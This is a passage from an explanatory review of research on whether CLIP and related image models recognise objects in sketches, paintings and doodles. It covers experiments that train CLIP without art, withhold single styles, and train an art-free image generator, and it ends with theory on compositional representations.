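Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, interpret the pruning experiment differently, comparing it to an unseen-combination test. In their view, the pruning removed sketches of the tested objects but left sketches of other things, photographs of the tested objects and art in many other styles. If the model still recognised most of the sketches it had recognised before, it may have combined what it had learned about those objects with what it had learned about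 sketches. Kempf and colleagues say this could be the main reason for the sustained scores, but that further analysis would have to rule out other factors. Their own experiments, with much smaller datasets, found that CLIP has a weak ability to do this.

The 2023 paper had left open whether CLIP could generalise from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to sketches of dogs. Kempf and colleagues' reading therefore fits what the original team thought they had done. It also agrees with Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the remaining art was important. The disagreement is about how far the model had to generalise from that art. If the pruned data still had many sketched teapots, the model only needed to recognise familiar material, but if hardly any of the sketches were of teapots, it must have combined what it had learned about sketches and about teapots, as in the looser version of the coverage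 explanation.

The pruned dataset probably lies somewhere between these cases. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches of each object, each with its own cut-off, so an ordinary line drawing of a teapot in LAION has a good chance of being too close to one of them. But the rule deletes images for being close to a test picture, regardless of what they show, so unusual drawings of teapots could survive, as could teapots in paintings and comic strips. The later count doesn't measure how many did, because the classifier sorted the images by style, not by object.

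## Training models without any artworks

The pruned training sets of the similarity-gap study still contained more than 11 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further by training CLIP on web images that included almost no art. They knew of no earlier experiment that had controlled style across tens of millions of training images. Unlike comparisons of whole datasets, their experiment comes close to comparing two training sets that differ mainly in how much art they contain.

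### Sorting web images by texture

Removing the art from a dataset requires deciding what counts as art, which the team had avoided in 2023. This time they classified pictures by texture. They counted a picture as a natural image if it keeps fine detail, such as the strands of a dog's fur, and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled pictures that mix the two or consist mainly of text as ambiguous.

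The rule sorts pictures by their surface, so its labels sometimes differ from everyday usage. A film poster with realistic detail counts as a natural image, and so does a photograph of a pedestrian signal, although the signal shows a drawn figure. A photograph that has lost most of its texture through blurring or other changes counts as a rendition, and a tattoo on a clearly visible hand counts as ambiguous.

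A rough classifier first suggested labels for 19,000 images from LAION-200M, and one member of the team confirmed or changed each label by hand, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images, starting from a large CLIP model pretrained on web images. They prioritised precision, the share of images a classifier puts in a category that belong there, because stray drawings would spoil the experiment. They raised each classifier's confidence threshold until it reached 98% precision on a validation set, then chose the one with the highest recall, the share of a category's images that it finds. For natural images, this was a CLIP network retrained to choose among the three labels. For renditions, it was a method that estimates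 how much more likely an image is among renditions than among other images.

At 98% precision, the filter's recall was only 41% for natural images and 35% for renditions, so it discarded more than half of LAION's photographs along with its art. It produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, leaving about 127 million in neither. On 3,000 further images, precision was still 98% for renditions but fell to 95% for natural images.

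### Art in the training and test sets

The higher of the classifiers' two estimates for LAION-200M, 13.9% renditions, may still be too low. The classifiers count an image as a rendition only when both agree, which probably makes the estimate too low. Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-labelled 19,000 images, which they describe as random, and 4,978 of them (26%) were renditions. That share may be too high. Two of the three parts of the hand-labelled set contain exactly 1,000 images of each kind, so the sampling may not have been entirely random.

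ImageNet's few renditions hardly affect how well networks trained on it perform. The team used a filter with 90% precision to select about a million natural images from ImageNet and trained ResNet-50 networks on them. These networks scored about the same on every test as networks trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet, which included renditions.

The annotator also labelled 1,000 images from each of the standard test sets. The table shows the seven rendition sets and DomainNet's set of photographs.

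| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet sketches | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet doodles | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 |

About a tenth of the images labelled as paintings are photographs or look like them, and about a tenth of those labelled as photographs are renditions. A model that can recognise only photographs therefore gets some of the painting test right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that earlier scores on these tests are probably inflated. They list ImageNet-R among the most contaminated sets because the classifiers, at their ordinary setting, label 10% of its pictures natural, but the annotator found only 2% to be natural.

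To get cleaner tests, the team ran the strict classifiers over all the test sets and kept only the images that clearly belonged. This cut ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 images to 34,564 and ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 15,847. In the ImageNet-R sample, 86% of images were renditions, but the filter kept only 53% of the set, so it also removed many renditions. It presumably kept the pictures that look least like photographs, which would make the cleaned set harder than renditions in general for a model trained without art.

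### Accuracy with and without art

The team trained about 28 small CLIP models from scratch. Four of the training sets had 57 million images each. The first was LAION-Natural, and the second was a random sample of LAION-200M, which would contain roughly 4.5 to 8 million renditions. The other two were LAION-Natural with 13 million or 16 million of its images replaced by renditions. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, averaged over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

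| Training images (57 million) | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests | Renditions, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 | 21.98 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 | 40.66 |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97 | 40.78 | 40.48 |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.58 | 42.07 | 41.46 |

Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The model trained on the random sample did nearly as well on renditions with perhaps half as many of them in its training data, which suggests that the benefit levels off. But the comparison is imperfect because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images, some of which are partly drawings.

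Cleaning the test sets lowered the score of the model trained on LAION-Natural by four points, while the other models' scores changed by about one point or less. Some of the drop came from removing photographs from the art sets, and some probably came from the filter discarding borderline renditions. The model's accuracy on renditions in general is therefore likely to be between 18% and 22%.

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images, but did not show which kind of diversity matters. The models trained on LAION-Natural help to answer that question. On three test sets of unusual photographs, they had the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they had the lowest effective robustness of any of the models trained on web images, and were much closer to networks trained on ImageNet. Apparently, training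 on varied photographs makes CLIP robust to other photographs, but most of its robustness to art depends on having art in the training data.

### More photographs

Perhaps 57 million photographs are too few, and a model would learn what a dog looks like in any style after enough of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether the loss shrinks as the training set grows. For a training set of n images and a test set T, they computed

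r(n, T) = acc(Nₙ, T) / acc(Lₙ, T),

where Nₙ is a CLIP model trained on n images from LAION-Natural and Lₙ one trained on n random images from LAION-200M. A ratio of 1 means that a model does just as well without art in its training data. On the cleaned sets of natural images, the ratio was about 1 or slightly higher. On most of the cleaned rendition sets it was about 0.4.

The team compared training sets of 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images, and the ratio barely changed. If CLIP were gradually learning depiction-invariant concepts from photographs alone, the ratio should have risen towards 1 as the sets grew. The team conjecture that it would stay the same at larger scales.

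Accuracy generally rises with more training data, and if the ratio is constant, the photograph-only model improves on renditions in proportion to the model trained on random web images. The extrapolation is also uncertain, because the largest training set here is 3.5 times the size of the smallest, and OpenAI trained CLIP on seven times as many images as the largest.

### Mixing photographs and art

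Using separate sets of natural images and renditions, the team varied the share of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed, and recorded accuracy on both kinds of test. Overall results were best with one to three natural images per rendition. This held for every total size they tried, although they had only 16 million renditions for the larger mixtures.

By the classifiers' counts, LAION-200M has roughly one rendition for every four natural images, slightly less art than the mixtures that performed best when photographs and art were weighted equally. There would be little reason to add so many renditions for a model meant only for photographs, because they improved accuracy on natural images only marginally and the gains soon shrank.

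In a second experiment, the team trained models on different fixed numbers of natural images and kept adding renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on art. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model trained on 10 million natural images might need 4 million renditions to score 35%, while one trained on 40 million might need only 1 million.

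Extra photographs reduced the number of drawings required, which is the best evidence in the study for some abstraction. They would not have done so if recognising a drawn dog depended only on having trained on drawn dogs. CLIP must be learning something about objects from photographs that carries over to art, and it may then learn how to apply that knowledge from a modest number of renditions. But photographs are an inefficient way of learning to recognise art, since a small number of renditions raised the score on art more than a much larger number of photographs did.

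The experiment doesn't show whether the added renditions have to depict the tested objects. Sixteen million captioned renditions must include many dogs, teapots and bicycles. A model might recognise a drawn teapot by combining what it learned from photographs of teapots with what it learned about style from drawings of other things. Or it might have learned from drawings of teapots, with the photographs improving its recognition in general.

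### How far to trust the loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles, and that they have conclusively shown that art in the training data drives CLIP's robustness to renditions. They are milder in the one-line summary at the top of their project page, where they write that such images significantly influence CLIP's performance. The milder wording fits the numbers better. The model trained without art scored 17.81% on the rendition tests, which is less than half of what the same kind of model achieves when trained with art, but some sixty times the roughly 0.3% expected from random guessing.

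Some of that 18% may come from art that got past the filter. At 95% precision, up to 2.8 million of LAION-Natural's images may not be natural. The true figure is probably lower, because precision was measured on equal numbers of each kind of image, while LAION has more photographs than anything else. The strict filter also accepted 3.6% of ImageNet-R's pictures as natural, although the annotator had found only 22 natural ones in a sample of 1,000, so it does let through some pictures that a person would reject. The labelling rule also allows photographs containing logos and signs, from which a model could learn a little about flat, simplified figures.

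Other features of the experiment could exaggerate the loss. The team did not match the objects across its datasets, and it expects LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to contain different ones. For example, removing renditions removes nearly all pictures of triceratops, so a model that then fails to recognise a sketched triceratops may be unfamiliar with the animal rather than the style. This can't explain the whole drop, because most of the test classes are ordinary objects that people often photograph. A training set that matched the two kinds of image object by object would show how much of the drop it explains.

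The team also left out ambiguous images, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane or a collage of snapshots and cartoons. They expect these images to be especially useful to a model when they contain both photographic and artistic depictions. Leaving them out gives a purer test of training on photographs alone, but the experiment then measures what CLIP loses when all traces of art are removed, not only finished drawings and paintings.

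Finally, all the CLIP models had the same small image network. A larger one might learn more from photographs, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubt that photographs alone would be enough. They point to shortcut learning, in which a network solves its task with features people don't rely on, such as texture instead of shape. Fur is a good clue to "dog" in photographs, so training on more of them is unlikely to stop a network from using it. The steady ratio fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't examine which features the models used.

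### A generator trained on photographs

The image generator in *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it learned to imitate painters after training on photographs alone. *Art-Free Generative Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, examines how much prior knowledge of art a system needs in order to create it. The question matters to artists because many commercial and open generators learned from their work without permission. Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether a generator could start with no paintings and then learn a style only from artists who had agreed to contribute.

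Their generator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To make a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt. Its design follows Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used generator trained on 600 million images. Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the images in one of Stable Diffusion's main training collections contain artwork.

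They started with about 10 million photographs captioned by another AI model. First they removed images whose captions contained words related to art (4.7%). Then they used CLIP to compare each image with art-related terms and removed those that matched too closely (16.7%). They chose the cut-off by looking at examples. This left 9.11 million images. They then inspected 10,000 images from the original collection and 10,000 from the filtered set, and found art in 315 of the original images and about 70 of the filtered ones. More than half of the art remaining in the filtered sample was sculpture. That sample also contained three drawings, but no paintings or sketches.

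If the same rate holds for the whole filtered set, roughly 65,000 of its images contain some art. The original count of 315 also shows how often art turns up in a collection meant to contain only photographs. At that rate, nearly 2 million images in LAION-Natural would contain incidental art. This is only a rough guide, since the two collections come from different sources and the two teams defined art differently.

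A generator also needs a network that turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network, but CLIP learned from images as well as words and might bring in visual knowledge of art. Ren and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model trained only on text, and trained the rest of the generator from scratch on the filtered photographs. BERT may have learned that Picasso was a cubist, but its training included no images of his paintings.

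### Learning a style from a few paintings

Ren and colleagues then chose 17 artists and gathered between 9 and 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average. For each artist, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the finished generator. The adapter learned to minimise

L = L_S + w · L_C, with w = 50,

L_S = ‖ε_{θ∪θ′}(X_t, C\*, t) − ε‖²,

L_C = ‖ε_{θ∪θ′}(X_t, C, t) − ε_θ(X_t, C, t)‖².

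Here X_t is a painting with noise added up to step t, ε is that noise, and θ and θ′ are the weights of the generator and the adapter. The caption C describes what the painting shows, and C\* is the same caption plus a phrase such as "in the style of V\* art", where V\* is an invented name. The first term, L_S, trains the adapter to predict the noise in a painting when the style phrase is present. The second, L_C, penalises the adapter for changing what the generator does when the phrase is absent. Together they separate style from content, so a prompt that describes a picnic but omits the phrase should still produce an ordinary picnic image.

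Ren and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the results. Each worker looked at three works by an artist and picked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. After reliability checks, 2,242 answers from 42 people remained. In the first task, the systems restyled an existing picture. The table shows how often people preferred the photograph-trained generator with its adapter.

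| Compared with | Preferred the photograph-trained generator |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, given the artist's name | 65.8% |
| Stable Diffusion with the same kind of adapter | 52.6% |
| Stable Diffusion with both | 52.6% |
| Plug and Play, an image-editing method | 77.8% |
| InstructPix2Pix, another editing method | 60.4% |
| StyleAligned, run on Stable Diffusion | 34.8% |
| StyleAligned, run on the photograph-trained generator | 67.0% |

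The second row is the fairest test of what art in the original training data contributes, because both systems learned from the same few paintings through the same kind of adapter. People chose each almost equally often. Once a generator has trained on a few examples, earlier training on millions of artworks seems to help little with this task.

Earlier training on art does help StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference image without further training and so relies on what the generator has already learned. On an automatic measure of style similarity for new pictures made from written prompts, StyleAligned scored 0.47 when used with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the photograph-trained generator. That generator scored 0.34 with the adapter. People preferred the adapter's pictures to those from Stable Diffusion prompted with an artist's name 76.2% of the time, but to those from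 StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion only 31.5% of the time. When asked which pictures looked closest to real artworks, they chose the adapter's 17.5% of the time and name-prompted Stable Diffusion's 11.1%.

Ren and colleagues also used a data attribution method to estimate how much each training image, whether a photograph or one of the handful of art examples, contributed to a generated picture. For a picture of a buffet in the style of Picasso, the five most influential images were all paintings from the art examples. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the most influential images were photographs. Ren and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs may already contain the foundations of visual style. Three pictures are weak evidence for this, and attribution methods only estimate influence. Measuring it directly would require removing the images and training again.

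### Making a style and recognising objects in it

This generator is consistent with the LAION-Natural result because the two experiments tested different tasks. The generator was given about 22 paintings by each artist it had to imitate, whereas the CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural had, in principle, seen no examples of any style in the rendition tests. A closer comparison would train that CLIP model on a few sketches before testing it on others. The mixing experiments did something similar on a much larger scale, and a relatively small amount of art improved performance a lot once the model had plenty of photographs.

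Generation and recognition also run in opposite directions. A generator is given the objects in the prompt, has already learned from photographs what they look like, and has to change the colours, outlines and brushwork. A recogniser has to work out what a finished picture shows despite its colours, outlines and brushwork. Knowing one way of painting a dog is enough to paint one, but recognising painted dogs means coping with all the ways other people have painted them. Ren and colleagues' captions and training objective already separated style from content, whereas CLIP would have to learn that separation on its own.

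The user study also differed from a recognition test, because people judged which picture better matched an artist's style and didn't have to name the objects. The nearest available measure is an automatic score for how well a picture fits its prompt. The adapter's pictures scored 0.21 and name-prompted Stable Diffusion's scored 0.26. The photograph-trained generator also did worse on some ordinary photographs, probably because it had far less training data, so the lower score doesn't show that the objects were harder to recognise.

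A system can even invent a style without any examples of art. Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, used only photographs they had taken themselves. In their main method, one network looks at a photograph and chooses brush strokes, and a fixed program paints them. A second network then tries to reconstruct the original photograph from the painting. For a photograph s, the two networks learn to minimise

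d_rec(D(M(A(s))), s) + β · d_realism(M(A(s)), s),

where A is the network that chooses the strokes, M the painting program and D the network that reconstructs the photograph. The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the photograph, and the second how far the painting itself is from it. The number β sets how realistic the painting has to be. Because the first network can make only a limited number of choices about its strokes, it can't copy the photograph dot by dot and has to simplify. Their second method takes the look of one photograph, applies it to another, and then paints the result.

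Abrahamsen and Yao describe their work as a proof of concept and don't claim to match a human artist's sense of beauty. Their paintings of a dandelion and a pigeon show that simplified depictions can arise without any art to copy, although their simulated paintbrush builds in much human knowledge about painting.

The second network comes close to recognition across depictions, since it recovers a photographed scene from a painted one. But it only handles paintings by the network it trained with, and the two can settle on a convention that only they share. Without the realism term, the painting network would reverse light and dark about half the time, and the second network could still reconstruct the photograph because it had learned to expect the reversal. A model that recognises objects in a human artist's painting can't rely on such a convention, because it hasn't trained with the artist.

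## Withholding one style or one combination at a time

LAION-Natural lacks nearly every kind of art at once. Training CLIP on it shows what the model loses without art, but not whether it could have learned to recognise sketches by training on paintings and cartoons. Kempf and colleagues withheld one style at a time, in some experiments only for certain objects. Their training sets had roughly half a million to ten million images, far fewer than a web-scale model's, and were small enough for them to control which objects appeared in which styles.

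### The four training mixtures

The base of every mixture is a set of captioned images, almost all of them photographs. In the main experiments the base was ImageNet-Captions, the ImageNet pictures that Fang and colleagues matched with Flickr text. Kempf and colleagues added DomainNet's photographs, so that every model saw photographs of all 345 DomainNet classes, and then added different parts of DomainNet's five sets of renditions.

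They tested the models on renditions of 15 classes: aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. They drew these at random from the classes with an exact match in ImageNet, taking at most one from each broad group, such as mammals or tools. When they tested on sketches, the four mixtures were as follows.

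| Mixture | Photographs | Sketches | Other four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | All classes | None | None |
| All styles but sketches | All classes | None | All classes |
| Photographs and some sketches | All classes | The 330 untested classes | None |
| All styles and some sketches | All classes | The 330 untested classes | All classes |

They also trained comparison models with sketches of the 15 tested classes included, to see how well a model does when nothing is withheld.

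The second mixture tests a model on an unseen style, such as a dog sketch when the model has never seen a sketch. The third and fourth test it on unseen combinations, such as a dog sketch when the model has seen sketches of cats but not of dogs. Kempf and colleagues use this last example in their lay summary.

The test images stayed the same for every training mixture because some objects are easier to recognise in a sketch than others. If one mixture were tested on sketches of pizzas and another on sketches of axes, a difference in their scores might come from the objects rather than the training. For each tested style, the training sets were also about the same size, except that the photograph-only set was slightly smaller. Each model chose among all 345 class names, so guessing would score about 0.3%.

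### Sketches, clip art and paintings

The table gives percent accuracy on the 15 tested classes, averaged over three training runs. The figures come from the February 2025 preprint. Each column heading names the "tested style".

| Training mixture | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Infographics | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| All styles but the tested one | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
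| Photographs, and the tested style for 330 classes | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| All styles, but the tested style for only 330 classes | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| All styles, all classes | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 51.5 |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. When clip art was withheld instead, training on the other styles raised accuracy on clip art from 20.3% to 27.4%. Training on some styles can therefore help a model recognise objects in a style it has not seen, which a strict version of the coverage explanation doesn't predict. But both scores are well below those of models trained on the tested objects in the tested style.

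On paintings, by contrast, the photograph-only model already scored 34.1%, and adding the other styles did not raise the score. Kempf and colleagues note that paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some of DomainNet's paintings are natural images, so the model has less to learn from clip art or sketches. Even adding paintings of the tested objects to the training data raised the score only to 41.8%.

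Kempf and colleagues added styles one after another to find out which mattered. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles brought little or slightly lowered the score. When clip art was the test, sketches helped most. The researchers suggest that sketches and clip art may rely on similar visual features. This weakens the case for abstraction somewhat, because sketches would be partly familiar to a model that had learned from clip art to follow outlines. Sketches are an unseen style according to the dataset's labels, but the boundary between sketches and clip art is not sharp.

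Classifiers trained on labels instead of captions also benefited from varied styles. Their accuracy on sketches rose from 15.0% when they were trained only on photographs to 27.4% when they were trained on every style except sketches. CLIP was usually slightly more accurate, mostly in the unseen-combination tests, but the gain from varied styles doesn't depend on captions.

### Why some sketches can be worse than none

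Adding sketches of 330 other objects to the training data did not help a model recognise a sketched axe. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1% when the training data already included every other style, and from 19.5% to 19.2% when they otherwise contained only photographs. These drops are small, and scores varied by a point or so between runs, so the safer conclusion is that the extra sketches brought no benefit. In the clip art and painting tests, though, adding the tested style to photographs lowered accuracy by about three points.

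Every DomainNet sketch in the training data has a caption naming one of the same 330 objects. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model could learn from these captions that sketches show only those objects, which is true in training but false in the test. Given a sketched saxophone, the model may choose the name of another object that appeared in its training sketches, even though it recognises saxophones well in photographs.

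To check, they replaced those sketches with pictures from the about 550 ImageNet-Sketch classes that don't overlap with any DomainNet class. The model still learns what sketches look like, but the objects in them are not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them.

The new sketches came from a different source and showed more kinds of object, so the gain might have had nothing to do with the shortcut. A further experiment makes that less likely. Kempf and colleagues trained on both groups of sketches together, then removed the DomainNet ones a few classes at a time. Accuracy mostly rose as they did so, which would be unexpected if the model needed more sketches. Classifiers trained on labels had the same weakness, scoring 27.4% with no sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the 330 classes and 30.1% with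 sketches of objects outside the test.

The 36.9% is the study's strongest evidence for the looser version of coverage. The model had never seen a sketch of an axe or a penguin, but by combining photographs and other renditions of those objects with sketches of unrelated things, it came within about seven points of a model that had seen such sketches. However, the change probably hid the shortcut without removing it. The model may still associate pencil lines with the objects it saw sketched, but this no longer lowers its score because the names of those objects aren't possible answers. A concept of an axe that was fully independent of depiction would not depend on which other objects appeared in sketches.

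Nobody can arrange this for a web-scale model, since its developers don't know what users will ask it to recognise. The shortcut might matter less for such a model, because the web has sketches of many objects. It would presumably hurt most with objects that people often photograph but seldom draw, such as radiators, which Hendrycks and colleagues avoided when choosing classes for ImageNet-R.

### The failure on doodles

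DomainNet's doodles consist of only a few quick strokes. A model trained on every style, but without doodles of 15 of the 345 classes, correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles from the other 330 classes and 1.7% of doodles from the withheld 15. With doodles of those 15 classes in the training data, accuracy on them rose to 51.5%.

This is close to what strict coverage predicts. The model had learned to recognise objects in doodles and had learned about lions and tractors from photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, but it could hardly combine the two. The shortcut accounts for only a little of this, since the model trained without doodles scored 4.8%.

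Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the cause. DomainNet has no captions, so they wrote their own from six templates, such as "a {domain} depicting a {class}". They replaced {domain} with a general word, "image" or "picture", half the time and with a specific one, such as "doodle" or "quickdraw", the other half. Doodles look so unlike other pictures that CLIP may match them with their captions most easily by grouping them around the word "doodle", away from other pictures of the same objects. Doodles did form a separate group in the trained model.

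They then trained a model on general captions only. The separate group disappeared, and doodles mixed with other styles in the model's final lists of numbers. But accuracy on unseen classes didn't improve, at 0.7%, and accuracy on seen classes fell slightly to 46.2%. So two styles can look well matched in a model's output even when the model fails to recognise an object across them.

Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Do Generalised Classifiers really work on Human Drawn Sketches?*, place doodles at the highly abstract end of a scale of line drawings, with the outlines that software extracts from photographs at the other end. When they adapted CLIP to any one of three kinds of line drawing and tested it on all three together, it scored only 43% to 44%. Sketches therefore do not seem to be a single style that a model either knows or doesn't.

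Doodles are also difficult for larger models and other methods. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that a web-trained CLIP model had lower zero-shot accuracy on doodles, and attributes this to differences between doodles and CLIP's training data. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), researchers started with 20 DomainNet photographs per class and used an image generator to add pictures in the other styles. This considerably improved accuracy on clip art, paintings and sketches, but helped little with doodles, probably because the generator couldn't produce convincing ones. The gains on the other styles aren't evidence of abstraction, since the generator had most likely learned those styles from art.

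### Shared features and circuits

To explain why a model would transfer what it knows to clip art but not to doodles, Kempf and colleagues proposed that a network can recognise an object in an unfamiliar style only if it processes that style with much of the same machinery as the styles it knows. If it processes doodles separately, it can still recognise objects it has seen as doodles. For any other object, it has to rely on what it learned from photographs and paintings, and its processing of doodles may not connect to that knowledge.

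They looked in three ways for parts of the network that different styles share. One way used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's final output as a combination of a few features chosen from 4,096. For each tested class, they found the features that mattered most in each style and counted how many were the same in two styles. Training on varied styles raised the overlap by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches, compared with training on photographs only. These modest increases come from models trained on a larger web dataset, CC12M, because the autoencoder had extracted poor features from the main models.

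For the layers inside the network, they used a measure called centred kernel alignment, which compares how two styles arrange the same objects. Take the average list of numbers for each class among photographs and store these as the rows of a matrix X. Do the same for doodles to get Y. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold the similarity of every pair of classes within each style. The measure is

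CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC is a statistic that is large when the entries of two such tables vary together. If the network places lions near penguins and far from axes in both styles, the score is high. It is low if the arrangement in doodles is unrelated to the one in photographs. Doodles had the lowest scores of any style, and the difference was larger for classes that the model had not seen as doodles.

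The third analysis compared circuits, the sets of connected neurons that carry out a particular task. To find the circuit for photographs of lions, for example, Kempf and colleagues estimated how much setting each neuron's activity to zero would change the model's score for "lion". They kept the most influential 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. They repeated this for every class in every style. To compare two circuits, they counted the neurons they shared and computed a similarity score from 0 to 1 that takes the links into account.

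By this score, doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to the circuits of other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the other styles. Infographics were next lowest at 0.246, and clip art was highest at 0.281. These measurements came from the model with general captions, so they show that doodles follow a partly separate route through the model even where its final output mixes them with other pictures.

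The account is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Only one style fails this badly, and any other unusual feature of doodles, such as how few strokes they contain, would correlate with the failure equally well. The gap between 0.218 and 0.268 is also small for a difference between near-total failure and partial success. A stronger test would be to change the network so that doodles had to share more circuitry, then measure whether recognition improved. Kempf and colleagues changed the captions, which affected the final output but not the result.

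### Unseen combinations of objects

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested much larger CLIP models, trained on up to 400 million image-caption pairs, and found that they combine familiar things more successfully. However, the study tested combinations of objects, such as a dog and an umbrella in one photograph, rather than combinations of objects and styles.

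The tests were retrieval tasks, in which a model finds the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture, among thousands of candidates. Wiedemer and colleagues counted objects in the training data with Udandarao and colleagues' method, which checks both the caption and the picture. They kept the test examples whose objects all occurred in the training data but never all together. Depending on the training set, these made up 17% to 44% of the examples for finding pictures and 89% to 98% of those for finding captions.

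For each test example x, they computed an average training frequency,

f_avg(x) = (∏ f(o))^(1/n),

where f(o) is the number of training examples containing object o, and the product runs over the n objects in x. This geometric mean assumes that the model needs to know every object and that a weakness in one can't be made up cheaply by strength in another. Suppose umbrellas appear in 1,000,000 training images and accordions in 100 (invented numbers). The geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of accordions raises it to about 32,000, and getting the same increase from umbrellas would take nine million more pictures.

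This average consistently predicted success on both seen and unseen combinations, across network designs and training sets. Models found pictures about as well for unseen combinations as for seen ones, but were slightly worse at finding captions for unseen ones. Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

However, "never together" has a loose meaning in this study. A training photograph of a dog beside an umbrella doesn't count if its caption mentions only the dog. Captions often leave out background objects, which partly explains the very high share of unseen combinations in the caption task. Some of these combinations had probably appeared in the training images.

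The result also provides little direct evidence about sketched dogs. A dog standing next to an umbrella still looks like a dog, so a model can recognise each object separately, whereas drawing the dog in pencil changes how the dog looks. Wiedemer and colleagues say that their method can't reliably measure style, though they expect the finding may extend to pairs such as texture and shape in pictures of a single object. The results from small models in the sketch experiments only partly matched that expectation.

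CLIP is also worse at combinations that depend on binding, which means tracking which property belongs to which object, such as telling a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested nine CLIP image networks on artificial images, and accuracy fell steadily from pairings in the training data to entirely new ones. They argue that recent gains on such benchmarks partly reflect familiar pairings. On one benchmark, 79.8% of the correct captions contained pairings of objects and properties found in a common training set, compared with only 41.8% of the wrong captions. A model could therefore score well on it by choosing captions with familiar pairings.

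### Separate parts for object and style

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 describes what a network would need inside it to recognise a sketched dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider models whose final step is a simple linear classifier, as in zero-shot CLIP. They show that, under idealised conditions, the list of numbers for each image must be a sum of separate parts. For a picture with an object and a style, that means

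z = u_object + u_style.

The differences between objects must also be at right angles to the differences between styles:

(u_dog − u_cat) · (u_sketch − u_photo) = 0.

This would work because a classifier that tells dogs from cats by measuring how far z lies along u_dog − u_cat gets the same answer for a photograph and a sketch, since changing the style doesn't move z in that direction. If the style direction were not at right angles to u_dog − u_cat, turning a photograph into a sketch would shift every picture slightly towards "dog" or towards "cat". A shift like this may cause the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues found, though they didn't measure it in these terms.

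The proof covers very small training sets, such as one with a starting example and one more example for each feature, changing only that feature. With two features, this could be a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a dog and a sketch of a cat. The representation must have this structure if a classifier fitted to these three combinations is to recognise the sketched dog and make the same predictions when fitted to any other such set. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training will produce a model that succeeds in this way.

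CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image model, partly have this structure, and Uselis and colleagues found that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. This fits with partial success on sketches, since a model with the complete structure would lose no accuracy when it moved from photographs to sketches.

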